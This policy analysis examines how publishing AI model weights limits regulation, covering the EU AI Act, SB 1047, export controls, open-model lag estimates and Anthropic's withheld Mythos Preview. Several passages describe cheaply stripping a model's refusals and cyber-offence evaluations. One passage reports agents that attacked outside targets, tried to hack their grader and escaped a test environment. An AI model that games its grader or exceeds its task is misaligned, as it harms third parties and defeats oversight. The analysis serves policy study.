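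Article 93 is more useful before a provider publishes a model's weights. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything, and if the provider of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding. A promise to test the next model for three months before publishing it would be enforceable in the ordinary way, because the weights would not yet be public.

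Even a careful evaluation by the Commission would cover only the version it tested. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a model that passed its safety tests can have derivatives that would have failed them, and that nobody has to test a derivative before using it. They add that a model becomes harder to attribute to anyone each time somebody modifies and re-uploads it.

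### Who answers for a modified model

If the original developer can't control derivatives, the law could hold the makers of those derivatives responsible. The AI Act does this only in rare cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

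Few modifications come near that threshold. The heaviest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training. For the same model, the computing power needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so an attacker would need about 600 times as much training to reach the threshold. Removing a model's refusals with 51 examples takes far less training.

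Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few known modified models above the threshold. Cursor's vice president says the company used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had, which is about nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore have to meet a provider's duties for any version it offers in the EU. The rule applies to a well-known company with a product to sell but not to someone who strips the safeguards from a model in an afternoon, because that takes too little computing power.

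The rule has another purpose, which makes its high threshold more reasonable. Without that threshold, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its radiology reports might have to produce the same paperwork as Mistral. For modifiers who don't know how much computing power the developer used, the law firm Freshfields gives fixed substitutes, which are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose a "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale dangers) and a third of 10²³ for others.

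The Commission may also have some room to act against modifications that use less computing power than the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the threshold as a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model meets that test, however little computing power it took. But that would help only against people who offer the modified model to others and can be found. Someone who keeps a modified model to themselves isn't putting it on the market, and someone who uploads one under a false name is hard to trace.

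### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

Open-weight developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's machines, so the bill's shutdown requirement would in effect ban publishing weights. The legislature amended the bill so that a full shutdown covered only the training, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for other reasons, mainly that it targeted models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

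The amended duty would have been easy to enforce. The state knew which companies trained such models, could ask them to demonstrate the shutdown switch and could take them to court. But it would have achieved very little for published weights, because a developer could comply by turning off its own servers while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. A more promising provision in the same bill would have required companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model to be able to shut down their customers' machines, including those running a finished model. This would have made it possible to shut down some private copies, though only those run by very large customers.

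### What export law can reach

Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or information can leave a country or reach particular foreigners. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint has to be something people need and a government can withhold, so a file that anybody can download doesn't qualify.

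American export law mostly doesn't restrict published weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule excluded open-weight models. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. It adds that the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the control even for closed models.

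The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption also meant that a foreign company could narrow the reach of an American law. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model stronger than some controlled American one, the American model would no longer be controlled.

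Other parts of export law depend on what the recipient intends to do. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes "catch-all" rules that can cover software not on any official list if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to the military of a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Information in the public domain is generally exempt. That exemption doesn't cover an unpublished fine-tuned model, so a company that sent one to a weapons laboratory could be breaking the law.

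Such a case is hard to detect. Customs officers can't open an email at the border as they would a crate, so SIPRI expects enforcement to rely on audits and digital forensics. A 2025 white paper from the University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center calls it "near impossible" to show from changes in a model's weights what somebody intends to use it for. An investigator would need ordinary evidence of intent, such as a contract or an informant.

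A government could try to control published weights by requiring a licence to download them. Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy the openness that makes such models useful while doing little about misuse at home. An export control does not stop a criminal in the country where the model was made from using it.

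Export law can restrict access to a model when the government has a single company to notify. In June 2026, a government letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Harvard Law Review explains that the letter used an "is informed" requirement, under which the government can tell a particular company that it now needs a licence. Anthropic complied at once, although it is unsettled whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is an export. The government could not have sent such a letter to everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

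The American government has also considered acting against the Chinese developers themselves. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips and train its next model. It wouldn't by itself stop an American company from running Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, because the list only restricts what Moonshot receives.

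Export controls still work on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that use advanced chips covered by American export law now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion.

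The United States can enforce this rule through data centres, because they know their customers, can disconnect them, and need a steady supply of chips that it can cut off. The weak point is tracing customers, since a Chinese company might rent through a firm that hides its ownership. The rule is also poorly suited to limiting how models are used, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It treats a Chinese weather service and a Chinese hacking group alike, and it doesn't cover an American fraudster. A small group that rents ten accelerators may also be using too little computing power to count as significant under the rule.

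### Organisations with something to lose

These failures mostly involve people who can hide or who are beyond the reach of a court. Much of the world's use of AI goes through organisations that courts can identify and reach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most restrictions on open models, argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. It recommends that governments drop export controls that don't work and turn to these companies instead.

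| Who must obey | What they know | What they could lose | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company selling a product built on an open model | How its product works and who buys it | Sales, and access to a market | Its own product |
| A cloud or hosting company | Who pays, and which model is running if it runs the model itself | Contracts and its supply of chips | A customer's use of its machines |
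| A model-sharing site | What people upload and how they label it | Its business | New downloads from its own pages |
| A hospital, bank or law firm | What its staff use | Its licence to operate | Its own use |

Regulators already have strong powers over some AI products. Under the AI Act, national authorities can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a "high-risk" AI system if its provider doesn't correct faults in its paperwork, such as missing technical documents, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 83* page. Many of the systems that companies use to choose whom to hire count as high-risk. These powers apply whether the recruitment software runs on a closed model or a published one, because the authority is dealing with a seller who can be found and wants to keep selling.

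Limits are easier still to enforce on public bodies, because a government can tell them what to buy. Zhou lists bans on public purchases among the measures Americans are using against Chinese models in place of a general ban. A purchasing ban doesn't bind private buyers, but a government department is unlikely to run a forbidden model in secret.

Use is also more concentrated than the number of copies suggests. The company OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to many different models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic to OpenRouter's most popular models in 2026. The customers using those models could have downloaded the weights, but they evidently found it easier to pay somebody else to run them. A rule binding OpenRouter and the hosts behind it would reach all these customers at once.

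Model-sharing sites can do less than hosts. ARTEX, for example, spread after GitHub removed it. In the United States, an order to remove weights might also conflict with free-speech law, because it is unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

Professionals often have their own reasons to keep records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that it and others use open-weight models where data can't leave their own systems, and for work that needs an audit trail. An inspector may therefore still find evidence when a model runs privately. A solicitor who lets an unsupervised agent file false documents can lose the right to practise, without any involvement from the model's developer.

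If the rules for these organisations become too strict, some users will leave. A customer who dislikes identity checks can move to a host abroad or buy a machine, which is easy for somebody who needs only a small model. A business that serves a very large model to millions of people would have to buy and run a lot of hardware, and its customers and offices would still be within the regulator's reach.

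### Aims that need most people to comply and aims that need everyone

Whether this kind of enforcement is good enough depends on the rule's aim. Suppose 10,000 organisations and individuals can run a strong published model, and 99 per cent of them obey a law requiring a person to approve every important decision their AI agents make. If the aim is to slow the loss of office jobs, the law has nearly succeeded, because the other 100 are unlikely to employ many of the country's office workers. This kind of aim requires compliance only from the users who account for most of the model's use.

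Now suppose the law is meant to prevent a biological attack, and ten of the 10,000 want to carry one out. All ten are probably among the 100 who ignore the law, because a fine for using an AI model doesn't deter people who plan a serious crime. Compliance is still 99%, but the law may not have prevented any attacks.

Partial enforcement can still reduce such a risk, if it stops some of the would-be attackers. With n attackers who each have an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

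1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

When a single successful attack would be a disaster, a rule works only if almost everyone complies. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a deadly epidemic, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Stopping five of them reduces it to 41%, and stopping nine reduces it to 10%. Both reductions are valuable, but a 10% chance of a deadly epidemic is still too high to say that the limit holds.

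Mishcon de Reya objects that safeguards imposed on the companies that supply AI "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That seems right when the threat is a hostile state or an insider. The objection is much weaker where law-abiding organisations would cause most of the harm, as with job losses, careless decisions about patients or the misuse of personal data, because a rule that binds only those organisations would still cover most of it.

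Enforcement partly works against ordinary cybercrime. Offenders won't obey voluntarily, but each attack does limited damage, so a host that disconnects half of them prevents a good deal of harm. The same success rate would give little protection against a single group able to shut down a national power grid.

A rule that needs only most people to comply can also gradually stop working. If one insurer illegally replaces its claims staff with unsupervised AI agents and cuts its prices by a fifth, its rivals lose customers until they copy it or persuade the regulator to act. The regulator can miss some small firms that cheat, but it has to catch the large ones before others follow.

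## How far open models trail closed ones, and how long a restriction can hold

A government can order the developer of a closed model to limit who uses it and for what. The order restricts even people who ignore the law, because they have no copy of the model. It stops restricting them once somebody publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at the restricted task. How long the order works therefore depends on the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because people measure the lag in different ways.

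### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting back from the day its developer published the weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index of general ability that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

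| Open model | Lag on the day the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Ergo was not the best open model when it came out, so its 175 days measure how far Amazon trails, not how long the public had to wait. The other figures range from two months to just over four.

These lags are measured when an open model is released, which is when they are shortest. They then grow by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Raschka's method also gives the lag only for the highest level that a new model reaches. Suppose closed models score 50 in January, 60 in March and 70 in May, and no open model scores above 40 until one scores 70 in July. The lag at release is two months, but the public waited four months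 for an open model that could score 60 and six months for one that could score 50.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets a series of score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Across 17 tests, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private.

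The difference between public and private test results probably arises because developers of open models train on published questions or very similar exercises. Problems with the private tests may also contribute. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had some access to one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores. The true lag on unfamiliar work could therefore be somewhat under 8 months, though according to the analysis it is probably longer for real jobs, because closed developers learn more from paying customers.

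Epoch AI's general estimate is lower. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. Its 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues note. Mozilla got 4.4 months from different data, which track the length of task a model can finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can.

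All of these figures describe past lags, but a regulator wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which may take longer. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open developer that improved only as fast as OpenAI did would need that long, rather than four months, to gain 8 points.

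The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking for building web pages, according to Mozilla, but was well behind Claude Fable 5 at professional knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs. A restriction usually targets one dangerous skill, so the average lag across many harmless skills is a poor guide to how long the restriction will hold.

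### The lag in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The narrower kind consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

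Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The broader test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though nobody was defending the network. From the two results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

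Open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help a lot if the model fails at random, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported a longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Stewart puts GPT-5.4, from March, below it at 157, and two models from April above it, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

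Much of the difference from AISI's estimate seems to come from the choice of end date. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Counting back from that day, as Raschka would, gives a lag of under five months, because no closed model in Stewart's list had reached 160 before April. The two estimates are then close, and the trend AISI saw towards a shorter lag had at least not reversed.

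A July test of Kimi K3 seems at first to contradict this, because K3 scored far below the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model earns credit for each stage between reaching the faulty code and taking control of the target. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

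That large difference in score does not measure how many months open models are behind. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Right after such a jump, the best open model can be far below the new leaders and still match what closed models could do a few months before. AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

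The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got much less help from them. K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model ruled out most of the usual tests. K3 did complete the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

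### How long a limit binds everyone

Suppose a government restricts a level of ability for D months, starting on the day the first closed model with that ability goes on public sale. If an open model reaches the same level after L months, the restriction binds everyone for

min(D, L)

months, which is the shorter of the two. With a lag of five months, restrictions of one month and three months hold in full. A restriction of 24 months binds everyone for only the first five, about a fifth of its length. The table gives the share of each restriction that binds everyone.

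| Length of restriction | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 5 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| 12 months | 17% | 42% | 75% |
| 24 months | 8% | 21% | 38% |

Under every estimate of the lag, a one-month restriction holds and a two-year restriction is ineffective for most of its length. Disagreements about how to measure the lag therefore matter little for either, but they matter a lot for a restriction of about six months.

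Once open models catch up with closed ones, the restriction still binds anyone who uses only closed models, and it may still bind most companies if the law covers open models too. People without access to large machines also have to wait longer for an open model they can run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. So a restriction might hold for five months against a gang that rents servers, and for closer to twelve against a lone attacker with a gaming computer.

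The formula depends on when the count starts. Everyone who measures the lag starts from a closed model's public release, because outsiders can't see what a laboratory has in private. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in September, the measured lag is five months, but the developer had an eight-month lead. If the developer had waited until August to release it, the measured lag would have been one month, even though the open developers had worked no faster.

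Holding a model back gives society more time than the published lag suggests, even if open developers can catch up without using the model. If they do need it, the delay has a larger effect, because they can't start until the model is on sale.

### When the restriction changes the lag

The calculation so far treats L as fixed. But a slowdown that covers only closed developers would shorten it. Say that closed models are six months ahead, counted in months of progress at the usual pace. If closed developers slow to half speed and open ones carry on, closed models advance by half a month every month and open ones by a whole month. The gap shrinks by half a month each time and is gone in a year. In general, a gap of G months closes in

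G / (1 − s)

months, where s is the closed developers' speed as a fraction of the open developers' speed. At three-quarters speed, six months of lead would last two years. If closed developers stopped altogether, it would last six months.

The gap might close even without a slowdown. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models would catch up in about eleven months if those rates held, but they probably won't. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, and open developers may find it harder to lead than to follow.

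Following may be easier partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends a closed model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing power than learning to produce such answers from scratch. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so restricting that access would lengthen the lag.

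Suppose open developers need five months to match a closed model when they can train on its answers, and twice as long when they can't. A 24-month restriction that cut off those answers would bind everyone for ten months instead of five. If open developers couldn't match the model at all without its answers, the restriction would hold for all 24 months. A rule against letting the model work unsupervised wouldn't gain this extra time, because anybody could still buy its answers.

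How much open models owe to distillation therefore matters, but there is little public evidence on it. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American leaders, but not level with them. If that is right, a slowdown by closed developers would shrink the gap to a few months and then slow the open developers as well. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it sells the models that these companies are said to be copying.

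The same month, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, K3's test results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but few of attacks. It could then do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

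It is doubtful that distillation explains most of K3's ability. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. A late round of fine-tuning can be quick, so the accusation could be true, but Fable 5 could hardly have supplied most of K3's ability. Moonshot could have copied earlier closed models for longer.

The Decoder's explanation of the weak hacking scores has its own problem, because Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks either. Its hacking skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A model that had absorbed Claude's programming ability should have gained some of the hacking ability too, unless models learn a skill only superficially from copied answers.

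Moonshot attributed K3.1 Pro's better hacking to security material in its training, which is further evidence against distillation as the cause. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. If the chips were the main reason for Moonshot's progress, cutting off access to Claude's answers would lengthen the lag only slightly.

Open developers would presumably slow down, but not stop, without closed models to copy. Restricting access to closed models would probably lengthen open models' lag less in hacking than in general ability, because filters already block many of the most useful answers about hacking.

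### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. The model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), while the previous model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could also write code to exploit the vulnerabilities it found.

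Anthropic gave access to the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. It paid for up to $100 million of their use and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own code before the model, or a similar one, became widely available. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls such an arrangement "differential access". AISI calls the time gained "preparation time", which ends when the same ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

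Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK, and the first company had one after 16 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
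| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.5 was weaker at long attacks. In later AISI tests, it completed the 32-step attack in three attempts out of ten, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. Still, a company that restricts its own model can't count on the restriction holding even as long as the open-model lag if a closed competitor is free to sell a similar model. For a voluntary restriction, L is the time until the first rival model, open or closed.

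GPT-5.5 did not end the preparation time in AISI's sense, because OpenAI kept the weights and so could enforce its safeguards. GLM-5.3 came close to ending it. By October it had scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, just below Mythos Preview's 165, though Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it had crossed the threshold for ending the preparation time. Epoch AI's scores predate K3.1 Pro, so an open model may well have matched Mythos Preview by now, although in Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro was slightly behind DeepSeek's latest open model at writing exploits. On the present evidence, the preparation time was at least 143 days and perhaps more than 211.

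Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen sets of tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at writing exploits. Some people doubted that there was much to prepare for. AISLE, which uses AI to find software flaws, gave eight other models, some of them small and open, the piece of code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight spotted it, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had shown them where to look, and finding the right place is a large part of the work in a program with millions of lines.

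Defenders did use the time. In July, Stewart reported a spike in software flaw disclosures after Mythos Preview appeared, a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. The spike doesn't show how many dangerous flaws remain, and a disclosed flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 exploited the delay before users install fixes. Defenders therefore need to spend some of the preparation time delivering fixes as well as writing them.

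Lambert at first took the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release as a sign that the restriction had hardly been necessary. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. Criminals now had something close to it, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April. Lambert became less sure after Black October, the popular name for a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, but still expected a costly period of repairs rather than a collapse.

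Lambert's comparison would have been weak even if October had stayed quiet, because GLM-5.3 arrived after Anthropic's partners had spent nearly five months using a stronger model to repair their software. Attackers with Mythos Preview in April would have faced that software unrepaired. One would expect a calm September if the danger had been exaggerated, but also if the preparation had worked.

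## What publication does to plans that pace deployment instead of training

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders about five months before an open-weight model nearly matched it. A plan that slows deployment but not training may not give them much more time, however long it stays in force. The argument for this has six premises.

1. Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights.
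2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove most built-in safeguards cheaply.
3. Outsiders seldom see what a private copy does.
4. Licences and laws restrain mainly the people and organisations that a court can find and punish.
5. Open-weight models reach any given level of ability within months of the first closed model.
6. A few users whom no rule restrains can cause the outcomes that the plan should delay.

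If all six are true, a limit on deployment delays those outcomes by no more than the lag. Suppose a criminal group needs two months with a certain model to prepare an attack, and the lag is five months. Without a limit, the group starts on launch day and is ready in month two. A limit makes it wait for an open-weight model, so it is ready in month seven, whether the limit lasts one year or ten.

Premises 1 to 5 show only that someone beyond the reach of the rules will soon have the ability. Whether that is enough to produce a given outcome depends on how many people would have to use the model and what else they would need. The answer differs for job losses, attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

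### Job losses

One group can carry out an attack, but office jobs disappear on a large scale only if thousands of employers reorganise their work, and those employers file payroll and tax records. If an insurer replaces 4,000 of its 5,000 claims staff with agents, a labour inspector can see that the staff have gone without knowing which model does their work or where it runs.

Premise 6 is therefore weak for job losses if the limit applies to employers. If it applies only to developers of closed models, employers can lawfully switch to open-weight models as soon as these are good enough. Airbnb already uses an open-weight model to summarise support cases. A federal draft from June 2026 would have left this gap. It dealt mainly with developers of the most powerful models and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot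 a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). If such a law restricted closed models for two years and open-weight models trailed them by five months, employers would wait only five months for a lawful substitute.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wants policy to buy time by slowing job loss, but he doesn't propose limiting models to do so. Under his proposal, the government could block a release only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could accelerate those risks. For jobs, he suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Publication hardly weakens a tax credit for keeping a clerk, because the credit is worth the same to a company that uses Claude as to one that runs Kimi on its own servers.

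Foreign competition is a more serious problem for such policies. A company that has to keep its claims staff may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't, or may quietly buy the work from a contractor abroad. A regulator could forbid a large insurer to send work abroad, but could hardly police every small firm that orders translations or bookkeeping online. Open weights aren't the main cause of this problem, though, since a foreign contractor could use a closed model if its own government allowed it.

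### Attacks

Premise 6 is much stronger for cyber and biological attacks. One capable group may be enough, and it has no payroll to inspect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a rough timetable for one such danger. The essay, published in September, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The AI company Hugging Face was among the victims. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

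If that is right, closed models would reach this level between March and September 2027. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so they would follow between July 2027 and April 2028. These dates are rough, because Amodei was describing a worry and the lag may be different for the next jump in ability. Still, keeping closed models off the market until 2030 would do little to delay the open ones, except by denying open-model developers answers to copy. Such a limit would not have prevented the OpenAI incident either, because the agents escaped from a testing environment before any customer was involved.

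A delay of a few months helps more against some attacks than others. A software company can often write a fix within weeks, and defenders can use AI too. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event pointed out that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to investigate the break-in.

Biology may favour the attacker much more. In the July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Judging by Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, building the defences would take years even in the best case. If that work took two years, defenders would be only about a fifth of the way through it when an open model caught up after five months.

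A reasonable objection to premise 6, even here, is that a model gives a group the ability to attack only if knowledge is what the group lacks. Downloading weights doesn't give anyone a laboratory or the right materials, so controls on equipment and materials can still work after publication. Amodei fears that better models will lower those barriers too. Nobody can safely test this from start to finish, so the disagreement is hard to settle. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, since an attacker needs little besides the model, a harness and rented machines.

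### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The September essay cites this as the cause of the industry's much faster progress since the summer.

Publication would defeat a limit on this kind of research only if small groups could do the research with downloaded weights. The weights would give them an AI researcher, but not the data centre it would need. Testing a new idea about training usually means training a model, and leading models take enormous numbers of chips. A group with ten rented accelerators can use K3.1 Pro to attack a bank, but can't train the model's successor. Most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, so governments know roughly where this research could be done.

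*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law requiring these few companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Both essays also call for embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access to a company's systems, who could check that the company obeyed, but nobody could place an evaluator with every holder of a published model.

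The wait restricts what a developer does with weights that only it holds, so an open-weight model elsewhere doesn't make the wait unenforceable. But a laboratory could get around it by leaving its own new model idle and doing the research with somebody else's, unless the law also covers outside models. At present, an open-weight model would probably be little better than the laboratory's own previous model, but a rival's closed model might offer more of an improvement.

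The wait may be too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the wait to a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because the company continued its research with the best model it was already using, which was only slightly behind the new one.

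In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Between the simulation's two results, each extra day of waiting added about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months. This is a crude extrapolation from a single model of the future, but it suggests that waiting 60 to 90 days would fall well short of that aim.

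A delay of 126 days is also about as long as the average lag of four months. If a developer outside the rule started four months behind the leaders, it could catch up by the end of the delay by advancing as fast as they would have without the rule. It would need comparable computing power, and China has received only about a seventh as much as the United States.

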